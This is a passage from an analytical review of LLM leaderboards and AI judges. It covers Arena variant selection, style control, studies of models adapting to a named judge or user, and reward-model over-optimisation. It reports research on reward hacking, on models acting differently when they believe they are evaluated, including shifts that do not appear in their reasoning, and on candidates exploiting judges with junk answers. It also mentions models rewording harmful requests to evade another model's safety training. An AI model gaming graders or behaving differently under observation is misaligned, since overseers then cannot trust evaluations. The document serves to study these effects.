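where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and c(N) is a number that grows slowly with N. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for fifty. A gain of 100 points from ten variants therefore requires a standard deviation of 100 / 1.54, or about 65 points. This is a very wide spread for versions of one model. About a third of them would score more than 65 points above or below the average.

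The study does not use that figure consistently. An appendix to the revised version describes the same simulation as yielding 50 points from twenty variants, which requires a standard deviation of about 27. The appendix's worked example assumes a standard deviation of 20. It also replaces c(N) with the approximation √(2 ln N), which is too high for small numbers of variants (2.15 instead of 1.54 for ten variants).

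The spread in measured scores has two sources, real differences between the variants and sampling error:

σ² = σ_true² + σ_noise²

For a model that meets opponents of equal strength, the appendix puts σ_noise at about 347 / √n points after n votes. With 3,000 votes, this is 6.3 points. The formulas then give the following gains over an average variant, in points:

| True spread among variants (σ_true) | Best of 2 | Best of 10 | Best of 27 | Best of 50 |
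|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (identical models) | 4 | 10 | 13 | 14 |
| 20 | 12 | 32 | 42 | 47 |
| 65 | 37 | 100 | 130 | 147 |

With identical models, the whole gain is luck, and it tends to shrink as new votes pull the winner's score back toward the mean. Most of the gain lasts when the models differ. The lasting share is σ_true² / σ², which for a true spread of 20 points is 400 / 440, or 91%. The best of ten variants gains 32 points, and about 29 of those would remain after any number of new votes because voters really prefer that variant.

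The researchers also tried this in the real Arena. In March 2025, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena later pointed out that the study had left out the error intervals, which were ±27 for the higher score and about ±20 for the lower one. The 17-point difference is well within that range. The test shows that chance can easily move a model several places, but it doesn't support a gain of 100 points.

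The second pair was two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both serious candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Two draws from a normal distribution differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so a 38-point gap suggests a standard deviation of about 34 points, including sampling error. With that standard deviation, the best of ten variants would be expected to score about 52 points above their average. One pair is very weak evidence for such an estimate, but it makes a gain of a few dozen points more believable than a gain of 100 or nearly zero.

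### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the simulated 100 points came from a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily, not from Arena data. Its analysis put the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrived. *Feedback on Figure 7*, LMArena's technical note, explains that this simulation started from real Arena data and submitted the same model many times. The result is close to the 14 points in the table's top row. The two sides therefore simulated different situations, and a developer that tests 27 versions of a model is probably testing versions that differ from one another.

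In its note, LMArena argued that real differences between variants are "not a problem", because a benchmark is meant to help developers find their best model. It went further in a statement quoted by The Decoder, saying that if testing and data help models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing".

This position is reasonable if the ranking is meant to measure votes, just as a restaurant cheats no one by trying ten recipes on its customers and keeping the favourite. It is weaker if readers take the ranking as a measure of general quality, because selection rewards everything that wins votes. Suppose half of the variance among ten variants comes from quality and half from unrelated habits such as cheerful formatting. Then only half of the lasting 29 points reflects better answers. The rest comes from voters' tastes and would remain however many new votes were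 collected.

Voters' tastes may also differ from what other users want. The Arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out work on long documents, and its visitors included many developers fond of puzzles. Chiang and colleagues had also found that voters overlooked factual errors that experts caught. LMArena's defence therefore works best for a developer whose customers resemble the Arena's visitors and who releases the version it tested, which Meta did not do with Maverick.

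LMArena disputed several other findings:

- On open models, LMArena said that the study had counted only 8.8% of the Arena's activity as open because it missed open-weight models such as Llama, and put the true share at 40.9%. The revised study gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, which together come close to LMArena's figure.
- On favouritism, it said that any developer could submit as many variants as it liked, as long as the Arena had room for them, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.
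- On secrecy, it said that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024.
- On training data, it said that the 112% improvement came from Arena-Hard, a fixed benchmark with an AI judge, and so was no evidence about the Arena itself.
- On the frequency of battles, it said that it showed the best models more often to make the site more pleasant to use, whoever had built them.

The objection about Arena-Hard is correct, but LMArena offered no experiment with human voters in its place. Its answer on secrecy is less convincing. In the same reply, LMArena said it would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants. This suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear, and that smaller laboratories may not have tested several variants because they did not know they could.

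LMArena also planned to mark retired models and to label a score provisional if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The label would stay until the released model had collected 2,000 new votes. Those votes would reduce the effect of luck, but only partly if the old votes still counted. A 10-point gain from luck over 3,000 votes would shrink to about 6 points after 2,000 new ones. The new votes would not reduce lasting gains from appealing to voters' tastes.

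The study had recommended two stricter rules that LMArena's plans did not include: a public limit on private variants, for example three at a time, and permanent publication of every score. Publishing every score would let readers see how many variants a developer had tested to get its rank and how much their scores differed, though the developer could still choose the variant that voters liked best.

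### Style control

LMArena already had a tool for separating some of the voters' tastes from the rest of their verdict. Style control adds terms for the look of the answers to the Bradley-Terry model, which is a form of logistic regression. In simplified form,

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ_1 × d_1 + γ_2 × d_2 + …)

Here β_A and β_B are the strengths of the two models. Each d is the difference between their answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headers, and each γ measures how strongly that feature influences voters. The regression estimates the β and γ values together from all the votes. It can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model writes long answers in some battles and short ones in others. The published ranking uses only the β values, which describe how the models would compare if their answers had the same measured style. This resembles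 AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, except that all the models share one set of γ values.

Suppose a model is as strong as its rivals, but its longer answers add 0.2 to the sum inside the logistic function. It will win 55% of its battles. Bradley-Terry without style control attributes the extra wins to the model's strength and adds about 35 points (0.2 × 400 / ln 10) to its rating. Style control removes those points by attributing the extra wins to length.

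The Decoder reported that this correction lowered the tuned version of Maverick from second place to fifth. Its score fell from 1417 to 1307, but the difference does not directly measure the effect of style, because the two scores come from separate fits. The tuned version still ranked far above the released version, which placed 32nd without the correction. Either the tuning had improved the substance of the answers, or voters liked things about them that the regression did not measure.

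A regression on length and formatting does not measure flattery, a confident tone or humor, or whether a claim is true. Each feature that LMArena adds to the regression gives developers a reason to look for others it leaves out. The correction can also remove too much, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. Style control also does not prevent a developer from testing ten variants and keeping the one with the best style-controlled score.

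### The Arena as a business

In September 2025, LMArena, now called Arena, began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses of how its users judge their models. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June 2026 that annualised revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December figure. Customers pay by usage, so this revenue is not guaranteed to recur. By then, visitors had submitted more than 10 million comparisons.

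Some of the companies in the ranking are therefore also paying customers of the organisation that ranks them, though this is not evidence that payment changes anyone's score. Developers can now buy detailed information about voters' tastes, which in 2025 they got mostly from private tests and from the prompts that reached their own servers.

Small gains matter more now that the leading models are close together, with 14 points between first and third place in November 2026. Large numbers of votes have reduced the role of luck. With about 27,000 votes, as the leader had in early September, the best of ten identical models would gain only about 3 points. But choosing the best of ten variants with a true spread of 20 points would still gain their developer about 31 points.

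## June 2025 onward: experiments that tell a model who is judging

After the Arena disputes of April 2025, which were about what developers knew, Choi, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the first systematic tests of what models know about one another. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* calls this ability interlocutor awareness, which covers identifying the model one is dealing with and adapting to it. The study tests identification and adaptation separately, and a model can have one ability without the other.

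### Recognising a model by its writing

In the recognition tests, nine models from five families (GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral) both wrote answers and tried to identify which family had written an answer. Each model answered 100 items from six datasets covering mathematics, code, news summaries, chat, moral dilemmas and election questions. For each identification, a model read one task and one answer, then picked a family from a list or answered that it could not tell. The prompt named the features to look at, such as sentence structure in a summary or the checking of intermediate steps in a proof.

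Models were best at identifying texts from their own families. GPT-4o-mini labelled at least 84% of the texts by the two GPT models as GPT on every dataset. Texts from other families were much harder to identify, though GPT's and sometimes Claude's were easier than the rest. Choi and colleagues suggest that GPT's style is familiar because so much of its output is in other models' training data.

But an identifier that gives the same answer every time will also be right about its own family. On news summaries, GPT-4o-mini recognised every GPT text and no more than 1% of the texts by any other model. The study's main measure, the F1 score, takes such false alarms into account:

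F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of GPT texts that the identifier labels as GPT, and precision is the share of its "GPT" labels that are correct. An identifier that answers "GPT" to everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 2/9, because two of the nine authors are GPT models, so its F1 score is 0.36. The GPT family's actual score was 0.36 on news summaries, chat and election questions, and 0.37 on mathematics. Llama also scored 0.36 on news summaries. The highest score in any of these tests was Claude's 0.42 for recognising its own family's code, which may reflect some real recognition, but most of the apparent skill looks like a tendency for models to name their own family.

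Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found even less evidence that models can recognize their own writing. They gave ten models 1,000 texts of about 100 words and another 1,000 of about 500 words, and asked which of the ten had written each one. Accuracy was between 10% and 11%, compared with 10% for random guessing. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but received 94% of the guesses for the short texts and 97.7% for the long ones. GPT-4.1 always named itself, while at least half of the models never named themselves. GPT-4 was more accurate in the tests by Panickssery and colleagues, but there it had the easier task of choosing between two texts.

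Choi and colleagues also found that identifiers were right 33.8% of the time about models released before the identifiers' training data ended, and 14.9% of the time about later models. Random guessing among the five families would be right 20% of the time. The researchers conclude that exposure to a model's output in training is a major factor in recognising that model later.

Their detailed results suggest that the popularity of a name matters at least as much. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 both came out in July 2024, and four of the identifiers (two from Anthropic and two from DeepSeek) had training data that ran to that month or later. On average across the six datasets, those four identified GPT-4o-mini's family 44% of the time and Llama 3.1's 2% of the time. DeepSeek V3's guesses also seemed to depend on the task. It recognised Claude in at least 91% of Claude's answers to moral dilemmas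 but in no more than 10% of Claude's code.

Recognition was also imprecise. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to name the exact model version that wrote a piece of code, it was right between 0% and 26% of the time, depending on which version wrote it. A candidate in an arena usually has less evidence about its judge than these models had about the code's author, because it answers before the judge has written anything.

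### One answer for a named judge, one for "Anonymous"

In the judge experiment, Choi and colleagues had each candidate answer 100 questions that people had asked in Chatbot Arena, twice each. One prompt included the words "Your output will be evaluated by" and the name of the judge model, so the candidate did not need to recognise the judge. The other prompt called the judge "Anonymous". The named judge then read both answers, wrote a short comparison and picked the better one or declared a tie. Its instructions, much like those used for MT-Bench, were to ignore the order and length of the answers.

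Because the same model wrote both answers, a judge's preference for text from its own model family cannot explain a win for either. The comparison also holds the candidate's general ability constant, so any consistent difference should come from the prompt or from how the researchers presented the answers.

The study reports a win-lose ratio for each pair of model families. Each row in the table below is a candidate, and each column is a judge. Each percentage is the win rate of the identity-aware answer, calculated as ratio / (1 + ratio).

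| Candidate | GPT judge | Claude judge | DeepSeek judge | Qwen judge | Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1.10 (52%) | 1.22 (55%) | 0.80 (44%) | 1.27 (56%) | 1.45 (59%) |
| Claude | 2.19 (69%) | 2.00 (67%) | 3.76 (79%) | 1.75 (64%) | 2.28 (70%) |
| DeepSeek | 0.51 (34%) | 0.89 (47%) | 0.63 (39%) | 1.75 (64%) | 1.00 (50%) |
| Qwen | 1.12 (53%) | 1.50 (60%) | 1.11 (53%) | 2.04 (67%) | 3.11 (76%) |
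| Llama | 1.90 (66%) | 1.04 (51%) | 1.34 (57%) | 0.90 (47%) | 2.17 (68%) |

The ratio is above 1.0 in 19 of the 25 cells, favouring the identity-aware answer. The largest ratio, 3.76, occurred when DeepSeek judged Claude. DeepSeek did worse when it knew it would judge itself, with a ratio of 0.63.

The percentages are approximate because the study is unclear about how it counts ties. The main text defines the ratio as one answer's wins divided by the other's, while a formula in the appendix counts ties as losses for the identity-aware answer. With exactly 100 questions, that formula cannot produce some of the published ratios, such as 1.10, because 52 wins give 1.08 and 53 give 1.13. Some cells may therefore leave out ties or failed verdicts, or average the results of several models.

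### Which ratios differ from chance

If the judge's name made no difference, each verdict would be like a coin toss. With 100 verdicts, the standard error of the win rate would be √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. The win rate would fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, or a ratio between 0.67 and 1.50.

GPT's ratio of 1.10 before a GPT judge is well inside this range. A fair coin tossed 100 times has a 38% chance of landing heads at least 52 times. The true ratio could plausibly be from 0.75 to 1.6, so this cell does not show whether the name helped, hurt or did nothing. Claude's ratio of 3.76 before a DeepSeek judge has a plausible range of about 2.3 to 6.1, and chance would produce a result that extreme less than once in a hundred million experiments.

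Of the 25 ratios, ten lie above the range that chance would explain and two lie below it. We would expect about one outlier if names never mattered, so chance does not explain the whole table. But chance could explain nine of the 19 ratios above 1.0, including all four of GPT's. Across all five judges combined, GPT's identity-aware answers won only about 53% of roughly 500 comparisons, which is also within the range of chance.

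A lasting ratio of 1.10 would equal about 17 points on the Arena's scale, but the experiment was too small to find such an effect. An 80% chance of detecting a true ratio of 1.10 would require about 3,500 verdicts per cell.

A significance test also cannot rule out position bias. If the identity-aware answer always came first, a judge that favored the first answer would produce a ratio above 1.0 even if the two answers were equally good. The paper's description of the method does not mention swapping or shuffling the answers, and the identity-aware answer comes first in all four printed examples. In a random order, that would happen one time in sixteen. A judge that chose the first of two equally good answers 60% of the time would give a ratio of 1.5, enough to account for much of the table.

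Position bias can't explain all of these results, because it would raise every ratio in a judge's column. The GPT judge's ratios were 2.19 for Claude and 0.51 for DeepSeek. Even if the judge favors first answers, something in the candidates' answers must also have changed.

### What the study says about DeepSeek

Choi and colleagues single out DeepSeek in two ways, but their table supports only one of them, that DeepSeek is an exception as a candidate. Knowing the judge's name clearly helped it only when the judge was Qwen, and clearly hurt it when the judge was GPT or DeepSeek itself. The researchers say that DeepSeek adapted less than the others, but a ratio of 0.51 suggests that it did change its answers, in a way that the GPT judge judged to be worse.

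They also write that DeepSeek "appears to be the most challenging judge to adapt to", although the highest ratio in the table comes from a DeepSeek judge. The geometric mean of the ratios, which lets a 2.0 and a 0.5 cancel out, was 1.21 with GPT judges, 1.23 with DeepSeek and 1.28 with Claude. These three are too close to rank. DeepSeek gave the most ratios below 1.0, but there were only two, and one was for its own answers. The Llama judge stands out, as the researchers say, with an average of 1.86. They suggest that release dates may explain this, but a stronger preference for first answers or longer answers would have the same effect.

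### Tailored answers or better ones

Choi and colleagues interpret the table as support for reward hacking, with candidates optimising their answers for a particular judge. But they did not use human readers, a held-out judge or an answer key to check whether the identity-aware answers were simply better.

The printed examples do not settle the question either. In all four, the judge was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and it chose the longer, more detailed answer. Claude and Llama had written more when they were told the judge's name, while DeepSeek and Qwen had written less. The researchers infer that Claude and Llama predict o4-mini's preferences more accurately. But Qwen's ratio with the GPT judge was 1.12, so its loss in the printed example is not typical of its results.

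In one example, Claude wrote two answers about the growing conditions of wild sugarcane. The identity-aware answer had a separate section on sunlight and a note on plant spacing. o4-mini preferred it partly because it mistakenly judged that the other answer left out sunlight, when that answer listed full sun exposure. The identity-aware answer was longer and may still have been more useful.

In another example, someone asked Llama for the most interesting fact it knew. It wrote about mirror neurons when told the judge was o4-mini and about an immortal jellyfish when told the judge was "Anonymous". The models ran at their default settings, which allow answers to vary between runs, so Llama could have changed the subject even with the same prompt. The study didn't compare two answers both written for "Anonymous", which would have shown how often the judge preferred the first answer when neither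 prompt named the judge.

If the candidates were using knowledge of particular judges, that knowledge should be best for judges from their own family. The average ratio was almost the same when candidate and judge came from the same family (1.44) as when they did not (1.38). The identity of the candidate mattered more. Claude, for example, gained with every judge. On a logarithmic scale, differences between candidates account for about half of the variation in the table, and differences between judges for about an eighth. The rest comes from the particular pairing and sampling error.

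The models' dates support the same conclusion. The study's two Claude models had training data ending in July and October 2024, and its two DeepSeek models came out in 2025, so Claude's ratio of 3.76 with the DeepSeek judge cannot reflect training data about that judge or written by it. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, before OpenAI released either of the study's GPT models, yet its ratio with the GPT judge was 1.90. The candidates' training data may have covered earlier models from the same companies. The candidates may also have written fuller answers whenever the prompt named an AI model, and many AI judges score fuller answers higher.

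The study's experiment on cooperation gives better evidence that models can use another model's name, because the answers can be checked. One model explained a mathematics problem to another, which saw only the explanation and had to give the answer. When the explainer knew which model it was helping, the accuracy of weak solvers rose by up to 10%, while strong solvers hardly improved. We would expect this if explainers adjusted to the solver's ability, but also if they simplified their explanations for any named model, because simpler explanations would help weak solvers more.

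Some of the gain may have come from o4-mini giving the answer away. In one example, it had to explain how to find the probability that three dice add up to 16. When writing for the small model Mistral 7B, it worked out the probability as 6/216, although its instructions forbade revealing the final answer. When writing for an unnamed agent, it left the counting to the solver.

In a third experiment, models reworded harmful requests to get past another model's safety training. Telling them the target's name helped little. Their success rate with the name ranged from 0.75 to 1.16 times the rate without it, with no clear pattern. Models that gained more from knowing a judge's name also tended to gain more from knowing the target's name, but the correlation was only 0.39 across at most 15 pairs, which could easily be chance.

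### What the word "Anonymous" leaves open

According to the main text of Choi and colleagues' paper, the candidate wrote one of its answers without knowing who the judge was. The appendix shows that the prompt for this answer still mentioned a judge, called "Anonymous". This is a better control than leaving out the judge, since a model may change its answers whenever it expects an evaluation. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) cites earlier work in which hints of an evaluation led to longer explanations and stricter formatting without necessarily improving task performance. Both prompts in Choi and colleagues' experiment contain such a hint, so it should affect both answers.

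The two prompts still differ in the kind of judge they suggest, because "Anonymous" could be a person, while "DeepSeek R1" is clearly an AI system. Candidates may therefore have responded to the kind of judge rather than to the particular one. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) varied the kind of observer directly. In 100 debates about AI consciousness, they told copies of GPT-5.2 that university researchers were evaluating them, that an automated AI auditor was, or that no one was, among other conditions.

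Messages averaged 1,205 characters for human evaluators, 1,201 for the AI auditor and 1,198 with no one watching. Vocabulary variety rose during the debates by 24.9%, 22.2% and 20.6% respectively. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo take the 22.2% figure as evidence that models respond differently to people and machines, but the differences between the three conditions were not statistically significant. At least for this model and these two measures, replacing a human evaluator with an AI one made little difference. No one compared the quality of the messages, so the effect on a judge's verdict could be larger.

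A model given only a vague label can also form an idea of its reader. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models political survey questions and varied only what the person asking said about themselves. With no such information, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70% to 77% of 500 partisan questions. This share fell by 28 to 62 percentage points when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican. It rose by 10 to 17 points when they claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and changed by no more than 5 points when they claimed to be a university researcher.

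The models may have seemed to ignore the researcher because they had assumed one from the start. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked them to describe the person behind the plain prompt, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. The models also expected that person to want the answer typical of Democrats 75% of the time. These reports may not reflect what drives the models' answers. Still, the experiment shows that which identity a prompt gives can matter a great deal, and that a prompt without one is not necessarily neutral. If candidates read "Anonymous" as an ordinary person who wants a quick answer, Choi and colleagues may have measured the effect of that guess as well as that of the judge's name.

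### The missing false name

The clearest way to separate these explanations is to give the candidate a false name. The prompt says that Llama will judge the answer, for example, but DeepSeek actually does. Call W(n, j) the win rate of an answer written for name n when judge j compares it with the answer written for "Anonymous". The known result for Claude is W(DeepSeek, DeepSeek) = 79%. The missing figure is W(Llama, DeepSeek), and its value would change the interpretation:

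- At 79%, the correct name would be worth no more than a wrong one. Claude would simply write answers that DeepSeek likes better whenever it sees the name of a model.
- At 50%, the whole gain would depend on the correct name.
- At 70%, 20 of the 29 points above an even split would come from having any name in the prompt, and nine from having the correct one.

One false name is not quite enough, since a candidate might make more effort for some names than for others. If Claude took "DeepSeek" as a cue to write more carefully, those answers would do better before every judge. To remove this effect, an experimenter can cross two names, A and B, with the two judges they belong to:

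gain from the correct name = ½ × {[W(A, A) − W(B, A)] + [W(B, B) − W(A, B)]}

Suppose answers written for judge A win 79% of the time when A judges them and 69% when B does, while answers written for B win 70% of the time under A and 66% under B. Giving the model the correct name then raises the win rate by nine points under A and lowers it by three under B, so the formula gives ½ × (9 − 3), or three points. The other six points of the nine-point gain under A arise because telling the model that A is judging produces answers that both judges prefer.

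Choi and colleagues could have run this control without generating new answers, because each candidate had already answered the questions for five named judges. Assuming one model per family, showing every answer to all five judges would take 12,500 verdicts instead of 2,500. Accounting for position bias would double that number, because each judge would need to see the pairs in both orders.

Even if the candidate clearly did better when told the judge's correct name, that would not settle whether it had done anything wrong. A teacher also adapts to the audience when explaining fractions differently to a child and to an accountant. But the questions in this experiment came from people who wanted an answer for themselves. If an answer becomes more attractive to DeepSeek and less useful to the person who asked, the verdict no longer measures how well the answer serves that person. A panel of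 people could check for this by comparing the same pairs of answers.

Stating an identity also affects behavior outside judging. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had four models play a game in which each player decides how much to contribute to a common pool. Telling the models they were playing against themselves, rather than against "another AI agent", significantly changed how much they cooperated. Here too, one description is more specific than the other, and also testing the name of a different model would help show what the players were responding to.

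### Named users instead of named judges

A larger experiment from 2026 has controls much closer to a false name, but it varies the user instead of the judge. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, working for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined what they call user awareness, a model's ability to infer whom it is talking to and use that information. Models receive information about users in ordinary use. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, includes a logged-in user's email address in the text the model reads.

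The researchers created 280 user identities in four groups of 70: well-known people in AI, invented people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and invented members of the general public. They showed Claude each user's identity through an email address and a short memory file, and used the same four kinds of task for every user. Claude had to predict its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimate its chance of solving hard problems, grade other answers out of ten, and respond to requests that might be harmful. None of these tasks called for tailoring the response to the user.

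The average shifts were small. Compared with the general public, well-known AI figures made Claude 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had predicted and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve a problem. It also gave grades 0.11 points lower. Invented people at the same organisations caused smaller shifts in the same direction, so Claude seems to have responded partly to the organisation and partly to the individual's name.

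Some individuals had a much larger effect. Claude's confidence in its predictions fell by 5.0 points for Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character. That is nearly eight standard deviations from the average for the general public. Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers think this is an accident of training, since AI companies have little reason to train models to treat particular researchers differently.

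The team then tested 24 models from six families with Askell's name, two invented Anthropic employees and two ordinary users. Compared with the ordinary users, her name lowered the confidence of 22 models, 16 of them by a statistically significant amount. Grades also fell in most models. The team chose her name because it had such a large effect on Claude, so the results are a poor guide to the effect of an average name. When the researchers repeated the full experiment on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's name had the largest effect and Askell's ranked 45th.

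Models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning. In the main experiment, another AI model flagged such a mention in 118 of 14,066 trials (0.84%). Among the 24 models, GLM-4.6 mentioned it in 64% of its reasoning traces and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30%. The newest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63%. The shift in Claude's confidence also persisted when the researchers turned reasoning off. Someone who reads candidates' reasoning to check whether they adapt to a judge could therefore miss it. Beliefs about graders that a developer instils through training may leave clearer traces.

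The study adds evidence from much newer models that a recognised name can change behaviour on tasks where it should be irrelevant. It does not show that a candidate can win more comparisons by learning the name of an AI judge, because the people in the experiment were users and no one scored whether the answers suited them better. A fall of 1.4 points in stated confidence is also not comparable with a rise of 1.4 points in a win rate.

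The grading results bear more directly on AI judges, because in them Claude was the grader. Its grades shifted slightly, by 0.11 points, depending on whose account it was working in. That shift largely cancels out if one person runs the whole comparison, but it could matter when comparing scores that different people collected. Telling Claude to be objective narrowed the gap but did not close it. All but the longest of four detailed rubrics did close it.

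The design would also work for judges. Zhong and colleagues paired each well-known person with an invented colleague, so they could separate the effect of a famous name from that of an employer. A candidate could likewise be told that its judge is a real OpenAI model, an invented OpenAI model or an invented model from an unknown company, while the same judge evaluates all three answers. If the invented OpenAI name produced as large a gain as the real one, the gain would not depend on prior information about the real model.

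## 2025 to 2026: candidates trained on a judge's scores

Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores can fit a candidate to that judge even if no prompt ever mentions the judge. Training makes the answers that the judge scores highly more likely, which builds the judge's preferences and mistakes into the candidate's weights. Unlike preference leakage, this requires only the judge's scores, not text from the judge or a related model.

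### The 2022 finding on over-optimisation

Researchers had often seen models get worse when trained too hard on an imperfect grader. Three OpenAI researchers, Gao, Schulman and Hilton, measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its scores, and then optimised a language model against each of these. Training pushes up the small model's score, which is called the proxy score. The large model's score, called the gold score, is more trusted and serves as a check.

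At first both scores rose. Then the gold score peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks one, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gold gain = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from what the original model would write. The number α sets how fast quality improves at the start, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The curve peaks at d = α / 2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers, and falls to zero at d = 4, which would take about 24 million. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve, with log d replacing the d inside the brackets, and can move a model much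 further than best-of-n sampling can in practice.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the grader's scores cannot explain the fall in the gold score. It would only shrink the gain, as it did for the best of ten variants in the Arena. The grader's errors must have some other pattern, such as a bias that the model exploits more and more as training goes on.

Larger reward models and more training data both gave higher gold scores. Adding a KL penalty, which reduces the model's reward as it moves away from its starting point, did not raise the gold score in these experiments and had the same effect on it as stopping early.

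Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how the safe distance depends on the amount of preference data. In simplified form,

gold gain ∝ √min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds ln M, more optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. The law fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. It also shows how slowly data helps. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises ln M from 8.0 to 12.6, so the largest possible gain grows by only about 25%. For an AI judge that works from a prompt, there is no M to count, and a developer has to find the stopping point by measuring.

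### Tuned on one judge, scored by others

If a candidate has adapted to one judge, the obvious check is to bring in another. Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, provide the figures needed to tell how well this works. They left the candidate's weights alone and tuned the instructions it read before each question, using the scores of a single judge, Cohere's Command R+, as the reward. They then had that judge and three others score the candidate, the small model Command R7B, on MT-Bench:

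| Judge | Ordinary score | Score with tuned instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ (used in tuning) | 7.29 | 7.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.58 | 8.07 | 0.49 |
| Claude Haiku | 9.02 | 9.44 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.40 | 6.71 | 0.31 |

The gains from the three held-out judges, which had played no part in training or selecting the candidate, were 48% to 77% as large as the gain from the judge used in tuning. This comparison is rough, because the judges use the ten-point scale differently and Claude Haiku's scores were already less than a point below the maximum. Less of the gain carried over on Arena-Hard, which scores models from 0 to 100. The candidate gained 3.5 points there with Command R+ as judge and 1.2 with GPT-4.

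Several judges agreed that the tuned answers were better, but people did not see an improvement. Expert annotators, who did not know which answers were which, gave the tuned answers an average of 6.24 out of ten, against 6.22 for ordinary answers. On the mathematics and reasoning questions, where the final answer can be checked, accuracy was 44.2% with the tuned instructions and 45.9% without. Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the judges rewarded a tidier layout, since the tuned answers split their reasoning into paragraphs with clear headings.

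The other judges apparently shared many of Command R+'s preferences, so changing judges removes only the part of the advantage specific to the first judge. A large drop under a held-out judge is good evidence that a candidate has overfitted, but a steady score is only weak evidence against overfitting. The judges dated from 2023 and 2024, and the effect was smaller for stronger candidates. With Command R+ as the judge, the larger Command R gained 0.35 points and Llama 3.1 70B gained 0.16.

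Wang and colleagues found a similar case in experiments where they planted known biases in a judge. During training on instruction-following tasks, one of their models learned to praise itself. Its score on a separate test of instruction following fell from 31.7 to 23.7, but its Arena-Hard score rose from 10.3 to 10.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's AI judge is somewhat biased toward the habits the model learned.

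### Which of a judge's errors a candidate finds

A judge can have many flaws that candidates never discover during training. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which flaw a candidate would exploit first. Their judges marked answers to mathematics problems correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference solution. Earlier work had shown that such judges sometimes accept answers consisting only of a curly bracket or the words "Thought process:".

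Training can reinforce a junk answer only if the candidate happens to write it and the judge happens to accept it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of answers the candidate writes in each training step, and p is the share of those answers that fit the pattern. FPR is the judge's false-positive rate, the share of problems on which it accepts the pattern as a correct answer. The product of the three is the expected number of undeserved rewards per step.

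In one run, the candidate wrote 256 answers per step, eight for each of 32 problems. Before training, 2.13% of its answers merely asserted that some advanced method had proved the answer correct, and the judge accepted that assertion on 61% of problems. The exposure, meaning the number of undeserved rewards per step, was therefore 256 × 0.0213 × 0.61, or 3.3. The judge accepted another kind of empty claim on 90% of problems, but only 0.59% of the candidate's answers contained it, so its exposure was 1.4. By step 60 the candidate was regularly exploiting the first pattern, although testing the judge alone would have made the second look more worrying.

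Only 19 of 174,760 answers from the candidate, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, fitted any of the 14 patterns the researchers studied. Because the patterns were so rare, the researchers fine-tuned the model on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some with junk. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the model, so how often the candidate produced a pattern did not depend on how readily a judge accepted it.

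The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, two sets of problems and the three versions of the model. Nine more tested three new judges, and three controls used a model without planted junk. A pattern counted as exploited once wrong answers that followed it and that the judge accepted had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive checks. This happened in 12 runs.

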